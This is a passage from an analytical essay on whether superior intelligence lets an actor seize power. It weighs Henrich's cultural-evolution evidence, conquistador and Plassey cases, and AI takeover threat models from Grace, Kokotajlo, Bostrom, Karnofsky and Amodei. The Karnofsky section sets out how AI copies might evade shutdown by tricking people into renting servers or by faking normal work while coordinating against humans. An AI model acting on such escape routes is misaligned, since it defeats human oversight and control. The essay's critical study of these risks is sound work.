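The deaths of European explorers in places where local people lived comfortably are more vivid evidence for Henrich's view. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. Burke quarrelled with them and fired a shot, and they moved away. The explorers then ground nardoo themselves. It contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they did not use the local method of preparing it, which limits the harm. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

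In 1848, John Franklin's Arctic expedition abandoned its ships near King William Island, where Inuit hunters lived, and the 105 men who left the ships all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned about fur clothing and dog sleds from the Inuit, and sailed on in good health.

Henrich chose these cases because the explorers failed, and they had other problems besides ignorance. Franklin's men were already weak, and 105 people may have been too many for anyone to feed in that place. Still, intelligent and desperate men failed, over weeks or months, to work out things that local children learned by watching their parents. That is good evidence that general intelligence, at least at the human level, cannot quickly replace specific knowledge.

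Henrich's argument about Tasmania is more ambitious. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools. Henrich proposed in 2004 that they had become too few to keep their most difficult skills. In his mathematical model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical copy falls short by an amount *a*, but some copies are better than others, with a spread of *b*, and the best copy becomes the model for the next generation. If there are *N* learners, and the copies follow a long-tailed curve known as the Gumbel distribution, then on average:

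change in the best skill per generation = −*a* + *b* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

Skill stays level when ln *N* equals *a*/*b* − 0.58, where *N* is the number of people in the group, *a* is the typical loss and *b* is the spread. If the typical loss is eight times the spread, a group needs about 1,700 people to maintain the skill. A smaller group gradually loses the skill and a larger one improves it, even though people in both groups are equally intelligent.

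*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes an objection by the researchers Bentley and O'Brien, who suggest that the effect of population may come from two strong assumptions. One is the long-tailed curve, and the other is that learners pick out the most skilled teacher, when they might copy people at random or follow social cues. The shape of the curve makes a large difference. If the number of learners grows from a thousand to a million, the best copy improves by about 5.4 standard deviations on the Gumbel curve but only about 1.6 on a bell curve.

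Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less in models of cumulative culture under a different definition of complexity, and that the available evidence cannot settle which definition is right. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that critics have found small populations with very complex technologies, though Henrich has replied to them.

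The Tasmanian facts are also in dispute. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that the islanders lost simple bone tools but also made more complex things in the same period, including canoes and clothes. The same paper reports an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes after seeing the designs of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over time only when participants had one predecessor to copy, and even then they flew no further than the planes of people who learned alone. The researchers suspect that people with more designs to look at could not keep track of them all. A short experiment with paper planes is very different from ten thousand years on an island, but it is evidence against the idea that having more people to learn from always helps.

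Contact between groups may matter more than their size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* used computer simulations and found that the correlation between population size and cultural complexity rose from 0.27 to 0.47 when distant camps adopted each other's practices more readily. Camps that exchanged enough kept useful practices even when people were scarce. The uncertainty about Tasmania does little to weaken the broader claim that shared knowledge produces most human power. Much stronger evidence for that claim is that modern technology arose without any great change in the human brain.

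### Nations and small groups

Patel makes a similar claim about living societies when he contrasts a person's IQ with a nation's as predictors of income, a contrast that comes from Jones's *Hive Mind*. Jones calls the national link strong, meaning a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations alone don't prove that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Averaging over millions of people cancels out their individual luck, so national averages would correlate more strongly than individual figures even if intelligence helped only the people who had it.

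Comparing how much income goes with each IQ point is more informative. Jones describes a study of about 3,000 boys in Wisconsin who took an IQ test in 1957. At 53, the highest-scoring tenth earned about 60 per cent more than the lowest-scoring tenth. On a bell curve, the averages of these groups are about 53 points apart, so each point went with a little under 1 per cent more income. If that were the whole effect, a country whose average was 15 points higher would be about 14 per cent richer. Rich countries have more than ten times the income per person of the poorest, a gap far too large to be explained by how much more clever individuals earn.

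Jones attributes the rest to cooperation and saving, but wealth could also be the cause, since children in rich countries are healthier, better fed and longer in school. Or a government that keeps order and pays teachers, for example, could produce both. North and South Korea had much the same people and culture in 1945, and institutions account for most of the enormous difference in their incomes today.

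The data on national scores are also poor. The most widely used averages come from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and guessed others from their neighbours. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 82, while Lynn had put it below 70. International school exams are better, and Jones uses them too, but they largely measure schooling. He limits his claim that IQ tests roughly measure general intelligence to rich countries where test-takers are reasonably healthy and have some prospect of a real education. Comparisons between rich and poor countries do not meet that condition.

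Leavens and colleagues recount an early example of the same mistake. American psychologists who tested army recruits a century ago found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, attributed this to a decline in the quality of immigrants, although the long-term residents obviously knew more English and more about American customs. He later wrote that his conclusions were without foundation.

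Laboratory studies avoid these problems because researchers can give every group the same tasks. Anita Woolley and colleagues did this in 2010 with 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. This "collective intelligence" correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (about 0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

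Later researchers disputed this. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking did not help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. It is still unclear how much clever members contribute. The groups were made up of strangers who met for a few hours, so we can learn little from these studies about knowledge that accumulates over generations.

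### One machine or a society of them

If Henrich is even partly right, a machine would have to outdo a society to take power from people. Our technology comes from millions of people, though Grace thinks many people imagine that something a bit cleverer than a human would soon have technology a bit better than ours. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can buy a larger share of the same goods, but not goods that are twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though, as Grace notes, the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

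Grace allows that progress in some fields can depend on a few exceptional people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first program to solve a ten has surpassed all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. The argument from culture is therefore weaker against threat models in which a machine needs one brilliant idea than against those in which it needs factories, supplies and a workforce.

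The same argument is less reassuring about machines that have read most of what people have written, because they are not in Alice's position. Burke died because he did not know how to prepare nardoo, which is now described in print and which he could have learned from a language model. A reader of the online post argues that the code and computing power for a modern language model would have achieved little in 1950, because there was no internet to train it on. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She notes that people also learn from customs, working beside others and objects such as factories, but she expects that machines could learn in these ways too if people let them.

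An AI that has read everything does not have a lead over humanity from that alone, because humanity has the same books. MIRI suggests that a person who travelled back a thousand years with modern knowledge and technology could conceivably reach a dominant position. MIRI uses this example to show what a machine might gain by thinking fast, but the traveller's advantage would come from centuries of other people's work. For a similar advantage, a machine would need a large body of knowledge that people lacked. Grace sees no reason to expect a moderately superhuman AI to build up such knowledge, just as households today don't try to develop their own private technology when they can sell their labour and buy what they need.

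*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* questions whether we should think of these models as agents. If a model is more like a library or a printing press, it gives people access to what other people know, and any power goes to those who use it. This comparison fits a question-answering chatbot better than a program that pursues a goal for days with little supervision.

Grace also compares AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and accomplish far more than any individual could, but people have mostly kept them under control. One possible reason is that corporations consist of humans, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. A large group of AI systems, perhaps copies of a single model, might have no members who would do this. If the systems cooperated well, they would have much of what made human societies powerful.

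Grace thinks the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they direct at gaining power. If their combined capability were only slightly greater than von Neumann's, they probably could not take over the world, but they probably could if it matched that of a million modern civilisations. She does not estimate where between these levels the danger would begin.

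## Historical cases of small groups that gained great power, and of brilliant people who did not

Grace expects the danger to begin somewhere between the capability of a single von Neumann and that of a million modern civilisations, which is a very wide range. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, argued from history in 2020 that it begins nearer the von Neumann end. He was answering people, including Grace, who think that anyone who takes over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined. His counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. In the early sixteenth century, each of them led a few hundred to about a thousand Europeans against far more populous states and won.

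Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the post on encyclopaedia articles. He later read several long histories and concluded that his argument held up. Specialists would mostly accept the outline of his stories, but many would object to his explanation of them.

### Three conquests

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 against the governor's orders and landed on the Mexican coast in April. According to the University of Idaho's *Aztec empire in 1519*, he had about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and 10 cannon, as well as 200 to 300 enslaved Cubans and Africans who carried loads and cooked. The Aztec empire had several million people, about 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. In September Cortés fought the independent state of Tlaxcala, which then became his ally. HistoryNet reports that 2,000 Tlaxcalans were with him when he entered the capital on 8 November. By the usual account,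 he soon took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage.

In 1520 the governor sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and took its survivors into his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city revolted, and at the end of June the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors. After a siege of 75 days, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, the city surrendered on 13 August.

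Lakeman, in *Conquest of the Incas*, counts 168 soldiers in Pizarro's army, 62 of them on horseback, with about a dozen primitive guns and four cannon, against an Inca empire of 8 to 10 million people. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a four-year civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca in November 1532. Pizarro's men ambushed his escort and captured him. For months they gave orders through him and collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. Then they killed him and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas who had sided with Huáscar. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out several columns of reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

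Portugal planned to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its key ports rather than by conquering empires. Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, usually with about a thousand Europeans, and his opponents sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but in that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and he secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. He had also lost Goa within months of first capturing it and had to retake it.

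Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of these victories. The Spaniards had horses and steel, and Portuguese ships were better than local ones. But the Aztecs could still kill a man in steel armour, and Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while the Incas did not foresee that Pizarro would kidnap their emperor.

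Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with little initial information, a tiny share of the resources and only a modest lead in technology and cunning. If so, an actor may not need a very large lead to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning one that lets it overcome all opposition. He suggests that, rather than robots fighting humans, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that by the end the advisers might be the real rulers.

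Commenters disputed his low estimate of the technology. One quoted a military historian who thinks that any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would have given an Old World army a probably overwhelming advantage in the Americas. On this view, a Roman legion would have had much the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. If so, less of the conquerors' success was due to cunning, at least in the Americas.

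Kokotajlo says the conquerors' cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands. Pizarro modelled his plan on what Cortés had done, while the Incas knew nothing about the fall of Mexico. Kokotajlo later compared the Incas with the Japanese government, which learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853. He thinks being well informed may have helped Japan keep its independence.

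The conquerors, then, had more information. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and says that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The analogy depends on that claim, and the conquests provide little evidence for it. The explorers who died at Cooper Creek were intelligent but did not gain the local knowledge they needed in time. Cortés also arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico. He learned quickly, but largely from other people. Malintzin, a young woman whom a Maya town gave him as a slave, became his interpreter and made his diplomacy possible.

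### Disease and disorder

Matthew Barnett, writing about the post in an AI safety newsletter, replied that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Citing Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann, he argued that smallpox and other diseases destroyed the American states, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Unlike the Aztecs, Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases. Barnett therefore thought the lesson for AI was the danger of engineered pandemics, which does not depend on there being any precedent of clever conquerors.

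Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque. He added that an empire of 5 million people outnumbers 500 soldiers by 10,000 to one. If disease kills nine-tenths of the people, the survivors still outnumber the soldiers by 1,000 to one, so the victory needs another explanation. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its officers are dead, nobody tends the crops, and there may be no working state left to fight.

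After this exchange, Kokotajlo suggested that chaos and disruption might be a third factor alongside technology and cunning, and he limited his conclusion to times of disorder. He thought this limit mattered little because civil wars and revolts are common, and after more reading he withdrew it.

Historians' evidence doesn't support either man's use of the 90 per cent figure. The New York Review of Books describes a loss of that size in Mexico over almost a century, so most of those deaths came after Cortés had won. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 with the force the governor had sent to arrest Cortés, and scholars disagree about how bad this first epidemic was. Francis Brooks called it a mild attack with little lasting effect, but McCaa (1995) disputed this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

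Less is certain about Peru. Lakeman estimates that the epidemic before Pizarro's invasion killed around 200,000 people, or 2 to 2.5 per cent of the population, while Barnett cited a loss of 60 to 90 per cent within a few years. The usual story is that smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions whether smallpox was to blame, and a Peruvian scholar had already proposed in 1894 that the emperor died of an infection native to the Andes. Researchers have since found the first direct DNA evidence that Spaniards brought smallpox to the Incas, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, but the date of the first major outbreak is still unknown. Forced labour, hunger and violence probably caused part of the population collapse and made epidemics worse. David S. Jones, a historian of medicine,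 makes a related criticism of the phrase "no immunity", which can mean missing genes, a lack of childhood exposure, or bodies weakened by hunger and overwork.

The timing in Mexico helps Kokotajlo's case a little, because Cortés reached the capital and won his most important ally before anyone there caught smallpox. But the Aztecs drove him out before the epidemic reached their city, and he captured it only after the epidemic had struck. The disease killed many of his allies too. In Peru, disease probably mattered most by bringing on the war of succession, and the Incas might well have had one anyway. Kim MacQuarrie, the historian on whom Lakeman relies, writes that they expected a bloody struggle whenever an emperor died. Pizarro seems to have needed such disorder to succeed, but it does not seem to have been rare.

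### Who did the fighting

Another weakness of Kokotajlo's arithmetic is that it counts the whole population of Mexico as Cortés's opponents. Matthew Restall explains in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that fewer than 1 per cent of the attackers in the siege of Tenochtitlán were Spaniards, and Kokotajlo's own figures imply about the same proportion. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the Aztecs' language, and most of these came from towns that had been subject to the empire.

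The siege depended heavily on these allies. At the end of June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. They executed the captives on top of the Great Temple. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies then went home, and Cortés could not stop them. They returned in July, when the defenders were starving and had fallen back to one district of the island, and the siege soon ended.

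The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to join the Spaniards. They had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and they offered the Spaniards tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in his essay *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they expected the kind of politics they knew. In central Mexico a victorious city demanded tribute and recognition but mostly left the losers' religion and government alone. Spain was building a much more intrusive empire. A clever plan by Cortés was only part of the reason the Tlaxcalans lost so much. They had also made a reasonable but mistaken assumption about how Spain would rule.

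Restall goes further, and HistoryNet quotes him calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and managed to survive a civil war among Indigenous peoples. According to a review of Restall's work on the history site Not Even Past, Moctezuma was never Cortés's prisoner, and the Spanish captains did not control the final campaign. Much of the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes from his own letters to a king whose forgiveness he needed. If Restall is right, Cortés never ruled the empire through a captive emperor, and Kokotajlo loses a good example of both cunning and early success without the help of disease.

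This may undervalue Cortés. He persuaded men who had come to arrest him to join his army, and he kept his coalition together after a terrible defeat. Kokotajlo also says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. Cortés arrived as an outsider with 500 men and ended up in charge of the victors, which is unusual even if they had their own reasons to fight.

Restall also denies that the conquest was quick. When Tenochtitlán surrendered, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were the strongest powers in the region, and about a thousand Spaniards controlled very little of Mexico. Spaniards and their allies fought campaigns in and around the old empire for another 26 years. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of criticism that the important date is when the losers can no longer get rid of the invaders, even if full control takes much longer. That is a sensible standard for AI as well, but hard to apply.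 In 1521 the Tlaxcalans could probably still have destroyed the Spaniards, but they had little idea that they would later want to.

Kokotajlo describes the conquerors as private groups defeating states, which is partly true of Pizarro. Varon's *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* (1994) studies the conquest of Peru as a business venture. Pizarro's company raised its own money and soldiers. One of its largest backers was the lawyer Gaspar de Espinosa, from a prominent commercial family, who also used his influence at court on Pizarro's behalf. But Pizarro travelled to Spain for a royal licence before he invaded, and the king made him governor in advance. Cortés told everyone he met that he represented a mighty king, and ships from the Spanish colonies kept bringing him men, horses and gunpowder. Albuquerque was a royal governor with a royal fleet. All three had the backing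 of a powerful state, though it contributed much less than its full strength.

### Plassey

Judging by troop numbers alone, the British East India Company's defeat of Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, at Plassey on 23 June 1757 looks like another very unlikely victory. Robert Clive, who had come to India as a Company clerk, had about 3,000 men, of whom more than 2,000 were Indian soldiers in the Company's pay. The nawab had about 50,000. Clive lost around twenty men, and the victory gave the Company control of Bengal, the richest province in India.

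Most of the nawab's army hardly fought. Mir Jafar, one of its senior commanders, had secretly agreed to stand aside in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, the leading bankers of Bengal, supported the plot because they wanted to be rid of a ruler who had threatened them. A merchant named Omichund knew about the plot and demanded a share of the treasure, so Clive showed him a false treaty that included his share. On the day of the battle, rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder, while Clive's gunners had covered theirs.

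Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums, including £234,000 for Clive personally. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which had perhaps 20 million people. The Company spent much of this money on Indian soldiers and used them to conquer more of India. A few thousand men used the power they had to gain more, and people fear roughly the same from an AI that acquires money or computers.

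But the Company already had a royal charter and good credit, which made it a useful partner for bankers. A naval squadron and a regiment of the British army also helped Clive in Bengal. Clive's deceptions were skilful, but they worked because Siraj ud-Daulah already had powerful enemies at his court. Like the Tlaxcalans, these men thought they were using a foreign force for their own purposes, but in October 1760 the Company removed Mir Jafar and put his son-in-law on the throne.

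Patel's view that power comes from authority and trust fits Plassey well, since Clive won mainly by getting people with authority to change sides. But a newcomer without authority can still be dangerous, because he can gain it from rivals who each think they can control him.

### The scientists who built the bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project had far more academic ability than Pizarro's soldiers and built a weapon far more powerful than steel or gunpowder, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it.

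The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is an especially good example for sceptics, because he had great ability and a clear goal. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard had influence, but he needed Einstein's fame and the help of an economist who knew Roosevelt. The government's first response was to set up a committee with a tiny budget.

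By 1945 Germany was losing and Szilard wanted to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. In May he met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, with Szilard as a member and the Nobel laureate James Franck as chairman, wrote the Franck Report. It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. It also warned that a surprise attack would bring on a nuclear arms race, because other countries would soon have such weapons.

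The government had asked four physicists for advice, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory. They reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions the bomb raised.

Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had announced detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed the version of 17 July. The day before, the project had tested its first bomb in New Mexico, and a ship had left San Francisco with parts of the bomb meant for Hiroshima. Oppenheimer opposed circulating the petition at Los Alamos. The signed petition went through General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, and his office did not pass it to the War Department until 1 August. Truman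 never saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later, or afterwards.

Szilard was up against Groves's authority, and the scientists also disagreed with each other. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Few wanted to give up using it altogether. Because the scientists were divided, it is hard to know what a united and determined group could have done.

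The scientists were also indispensable only for a time. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no working bomb project, and the work went on without him. By July 1945 the army had the factories, the uranium and the designs, so refusing to continue would have achieved much less than it might have in 1943. A machine whose owners could copy its results and carry on without it would be in a similarly weak position, unless they still needed it for the next step.

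Some of the project's scientists did gain power. John von Neumann sat on the committee that chose targets in Japan, and in the 1950s he became one of the most influential advisers on American nuclear missiles. After the war, scientists lobbied Congress and helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. Fuchs commanded nobody, yet what he knew probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or more. He still needed a state that could turn that knowledge into a weapon.

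The project is also evidence about how much one brilliant person can speed up a large effort. Von Neumann's calculations helped solve one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos, how to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, but Grace remarks that his joining the project "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She finds it plausible that without certain people it would have taken twice as many person-years, but thinks the likely candidates were running things more than doing science. Groves, who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, fits this description. Within weeks of his appointment he had bought a huge supply of uranium ore and settled on Oppenheimer to lead the new laboratory.

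Grace's argument works best for tasks that involve building things. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on huge plants for enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and no insight of von Neumann's could have done that work by itself. She says less about what many von Neumanns working together might have done, though an AI that runs in many copies would be more like that group than like one von Neumann.

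### The trouble with chosen cases

The cases so far were all chosen because of how they ended. Kokotajlo anticipated this criticism. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, and predicted from the other two cases that he would find a third from about the same time. He also argued that three such conquests by people from one corner of Europe cannot be a coincidence, and that the conquerors did not fail many times for each success.

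They did have a good many failures. Pizarro's first expedition, with 84 men in 1524, soon stalled. His second ran out of supplies, and only 13 men volunteered to stay with him, according to Lakeman. Other commanders never got a later chance:

- Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lost about half of his hundred or so men in Yucatán in 1517 and died of his wounds.
- Ferdinand Magellan sided with one Philippine ruler against another in April 1521, much as Cortés did in Mexico, and died in the battle.
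- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four people survived.
- Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, took more than 600 men and over 200 horses into what is now the southeastern United States in 1539. He died there, and about half of his men never came back.

De Soto is the most awkward example for Kokotajlo's explanation. He had steel and horses, and he had learned from Pizarro how to capture an emperor. But he found many separate chiefdoms instead of a large empire, and capturing one chief gave him no power over the next. The Spaniards took Cuzco within about a year of Atahualpa's capture, but the last independent Maya kingdom, in a region without a single ruler, survived until 1697. A centralised state with resentful subjects seems easier for a small group to take over than many independent communities.

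We can't infer the odds of success from the successful expeditions without also counting the failures. Suppose that fifty expeditions set out, each with only a 2 per cent chance of toppling a large state. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and people would still remember that success five hundred years later. Kokotajlo would be right that such conquests are occasionally possible, but the next expedition would still very probably fail. Low odds are less comforting in the case of AI, since many systems might get a chance to try.

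The three conquests are also not independent. Pizarro followed Cortés's example, so Mexico and Peru amount to less than two separate tests. On the other side, people who cite Szilard have also chosen a case because of how it ended. By contrast, the chemist Chaim Weizmann found a way to make acetone for British explosives during the First World War. This helped him get to know the ministers whose support he wanted for a Jewish homeland, and he later became Israel's first president.

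The conquerors also differ from the machine people worry about because nobody selected them for intelligence. Lakeman describes most of Pizarro's men as poor and ambitious sailors, merchants, blacksmiths and masons, many of whom had bought their equipment on credit. Pizarro could not read. Lakeman calls Cortés illiterate too, but Cortés wrote long and persuasive letters to the king. Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a long war and was no fool. There is no measure of how these men compared in general competence, and judging it by who won would repeat the mistake about Stalin.

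Kokotajlo argues that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger. This is true if his conclusion is that a small group can win without overwhelming superiority. But the lack of such an advantage would weaken the premise that intelligence brings power, because luck, horses and local allies would then account for all of their success. A defender of the claim about AI would like these conquests to support both ideas, but they can't fully do so at once.

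These cases show that power can change hands quickly and that the winner can begin with a tiny share of the soldiers and money, which the remark about physicists leaves out. Someone who relies on humanity's numbers for safety has to explain why people would stay united against an AI when Mexicans did not unite against Cortés or Bengalis against Clive. The small groups in these cases needed rivalries they could exploit, and usually had the backing of a state or financiers. It is unclear whether greater intelligence could create such openings or only make better use of existing ones. Szilard foresaw the arms race more clearly than most of the people who ignored him, but in the summer of 1945 he had nothing to offer them in return for their help.

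## How AI differs from a human genius in scale, speed and copying

Szilard was one person who had to sleep and could attend only one meeting at a time, and his brain was much like the brains of the officials who ignored him. People who argue that intelligence brings power think an advanced AI would differ from him in all these ways, and that the careers of human geniuses are therefore a poor guide to what it could do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests comparing such a system with an average person among beetles and worms, rather than with a great scientist among average people.

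Davis answered that the gap might be more like the one between an elephant and a mouse. But Bostrom's case rests on more than comparisons with animals. He describes three forms superintelligence could take, and in two of them we can quantify the advantage.

Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence and thinks that any of them could eventually build the other two. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of steps. A cup that falls off a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, which would seem like more than an hour to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind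 and vastly cleverer.

The remark about physicists is only about the quality of thinking. No physicist has done a year's thinking between two meetings or advised every ministry at once, so human history is weak evidence of what someone who could do these things would achieve. Sceptics such as Patel think power comes from getting many people to work together, so they have particular reason to expect the number of copies to matter.

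### Human-level systems in very large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a remote worker can do. He leaves aside why they would attack humanity and asks whether an attack could succeed.

His answer depends on the fact that training a model takes much more computing than running one copy of it. The developer still has the computers when training ends and can use them to run many copies. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that a copy thinking at human speed needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. That much computing could supply 10¹⁶ seconds of thinking, which is about 320 million years, or 320 million copies running for one year.

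Karnofsky used estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that there could be several hundred million copies of a system built around 2036. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The number depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times the round figure in my example, there would be about 3 million copies.

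He expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and learn to use them more efficiently, so their number could reach billions. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he considered a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of copies, which would then do most of the world's thinking.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks the AIs would get around this by finding somewhere safe to run. They might pay people to rent servers for them, or trick them into it. They might also stay on a company's computers and make it look as if they were doing their jobs. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us through the internet.

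The argument requires the systems to act together. Some people expect rival companies' AIs to keep each other in check, and Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs sided with each other against humans. He is right, but he assumes that they would. Systems from competing companies might fail to unite against humans, as Mexico's peoples failed to unite against Cortés.

A company with one excellent AI system can make a thousand copies of it within minutes, whereas it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a physicist. When von Neumann died of cancer in 1957, at 53, nobody could replace him. Copies of one model also seem more likely to cooperate than different people are.

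A thousand copies of an AI are less useful than a thousand different people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Copying also helps the people in charge of the AI, who can test one copy in thousands of staged situations and learn something about all the others. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

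### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines all three of Bostrom's forms when he describes a future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), mostly to explain the good such an AI could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he treated the same country as a threat.

The system Amodei defines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software may slow them down. He thinks such a system could arrive within one or two years, or take much longer.

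Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all more capable than any statesman or scientist alive, appeared in about 2027 and could take ten mental steps for each of ours. He thinks a country of such people would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He answers the objection that these geniuses would have no bodies by arguing that they could operate existing robots and design better ones, and that people already get much done through others they have never met.

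Amodei's comparison of AI to a country of 50 million geniuses assumes much of what sceptics dispute. It supposes that all 50 million are better at statecraft than any living statesman, which means someone has already turned academic ability into general competence. A datacentre also lacks a real country's territory, army and recognised government, and it belongs to a company under another state's jurisdiction. Amodei puts most weight on whether the country would *choose* to take over. He considers it possible, but rejects the view that training must produce systems that seek power, which he calls a vague conceptual argument mistaken for proof.

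### Thirty thousand agents

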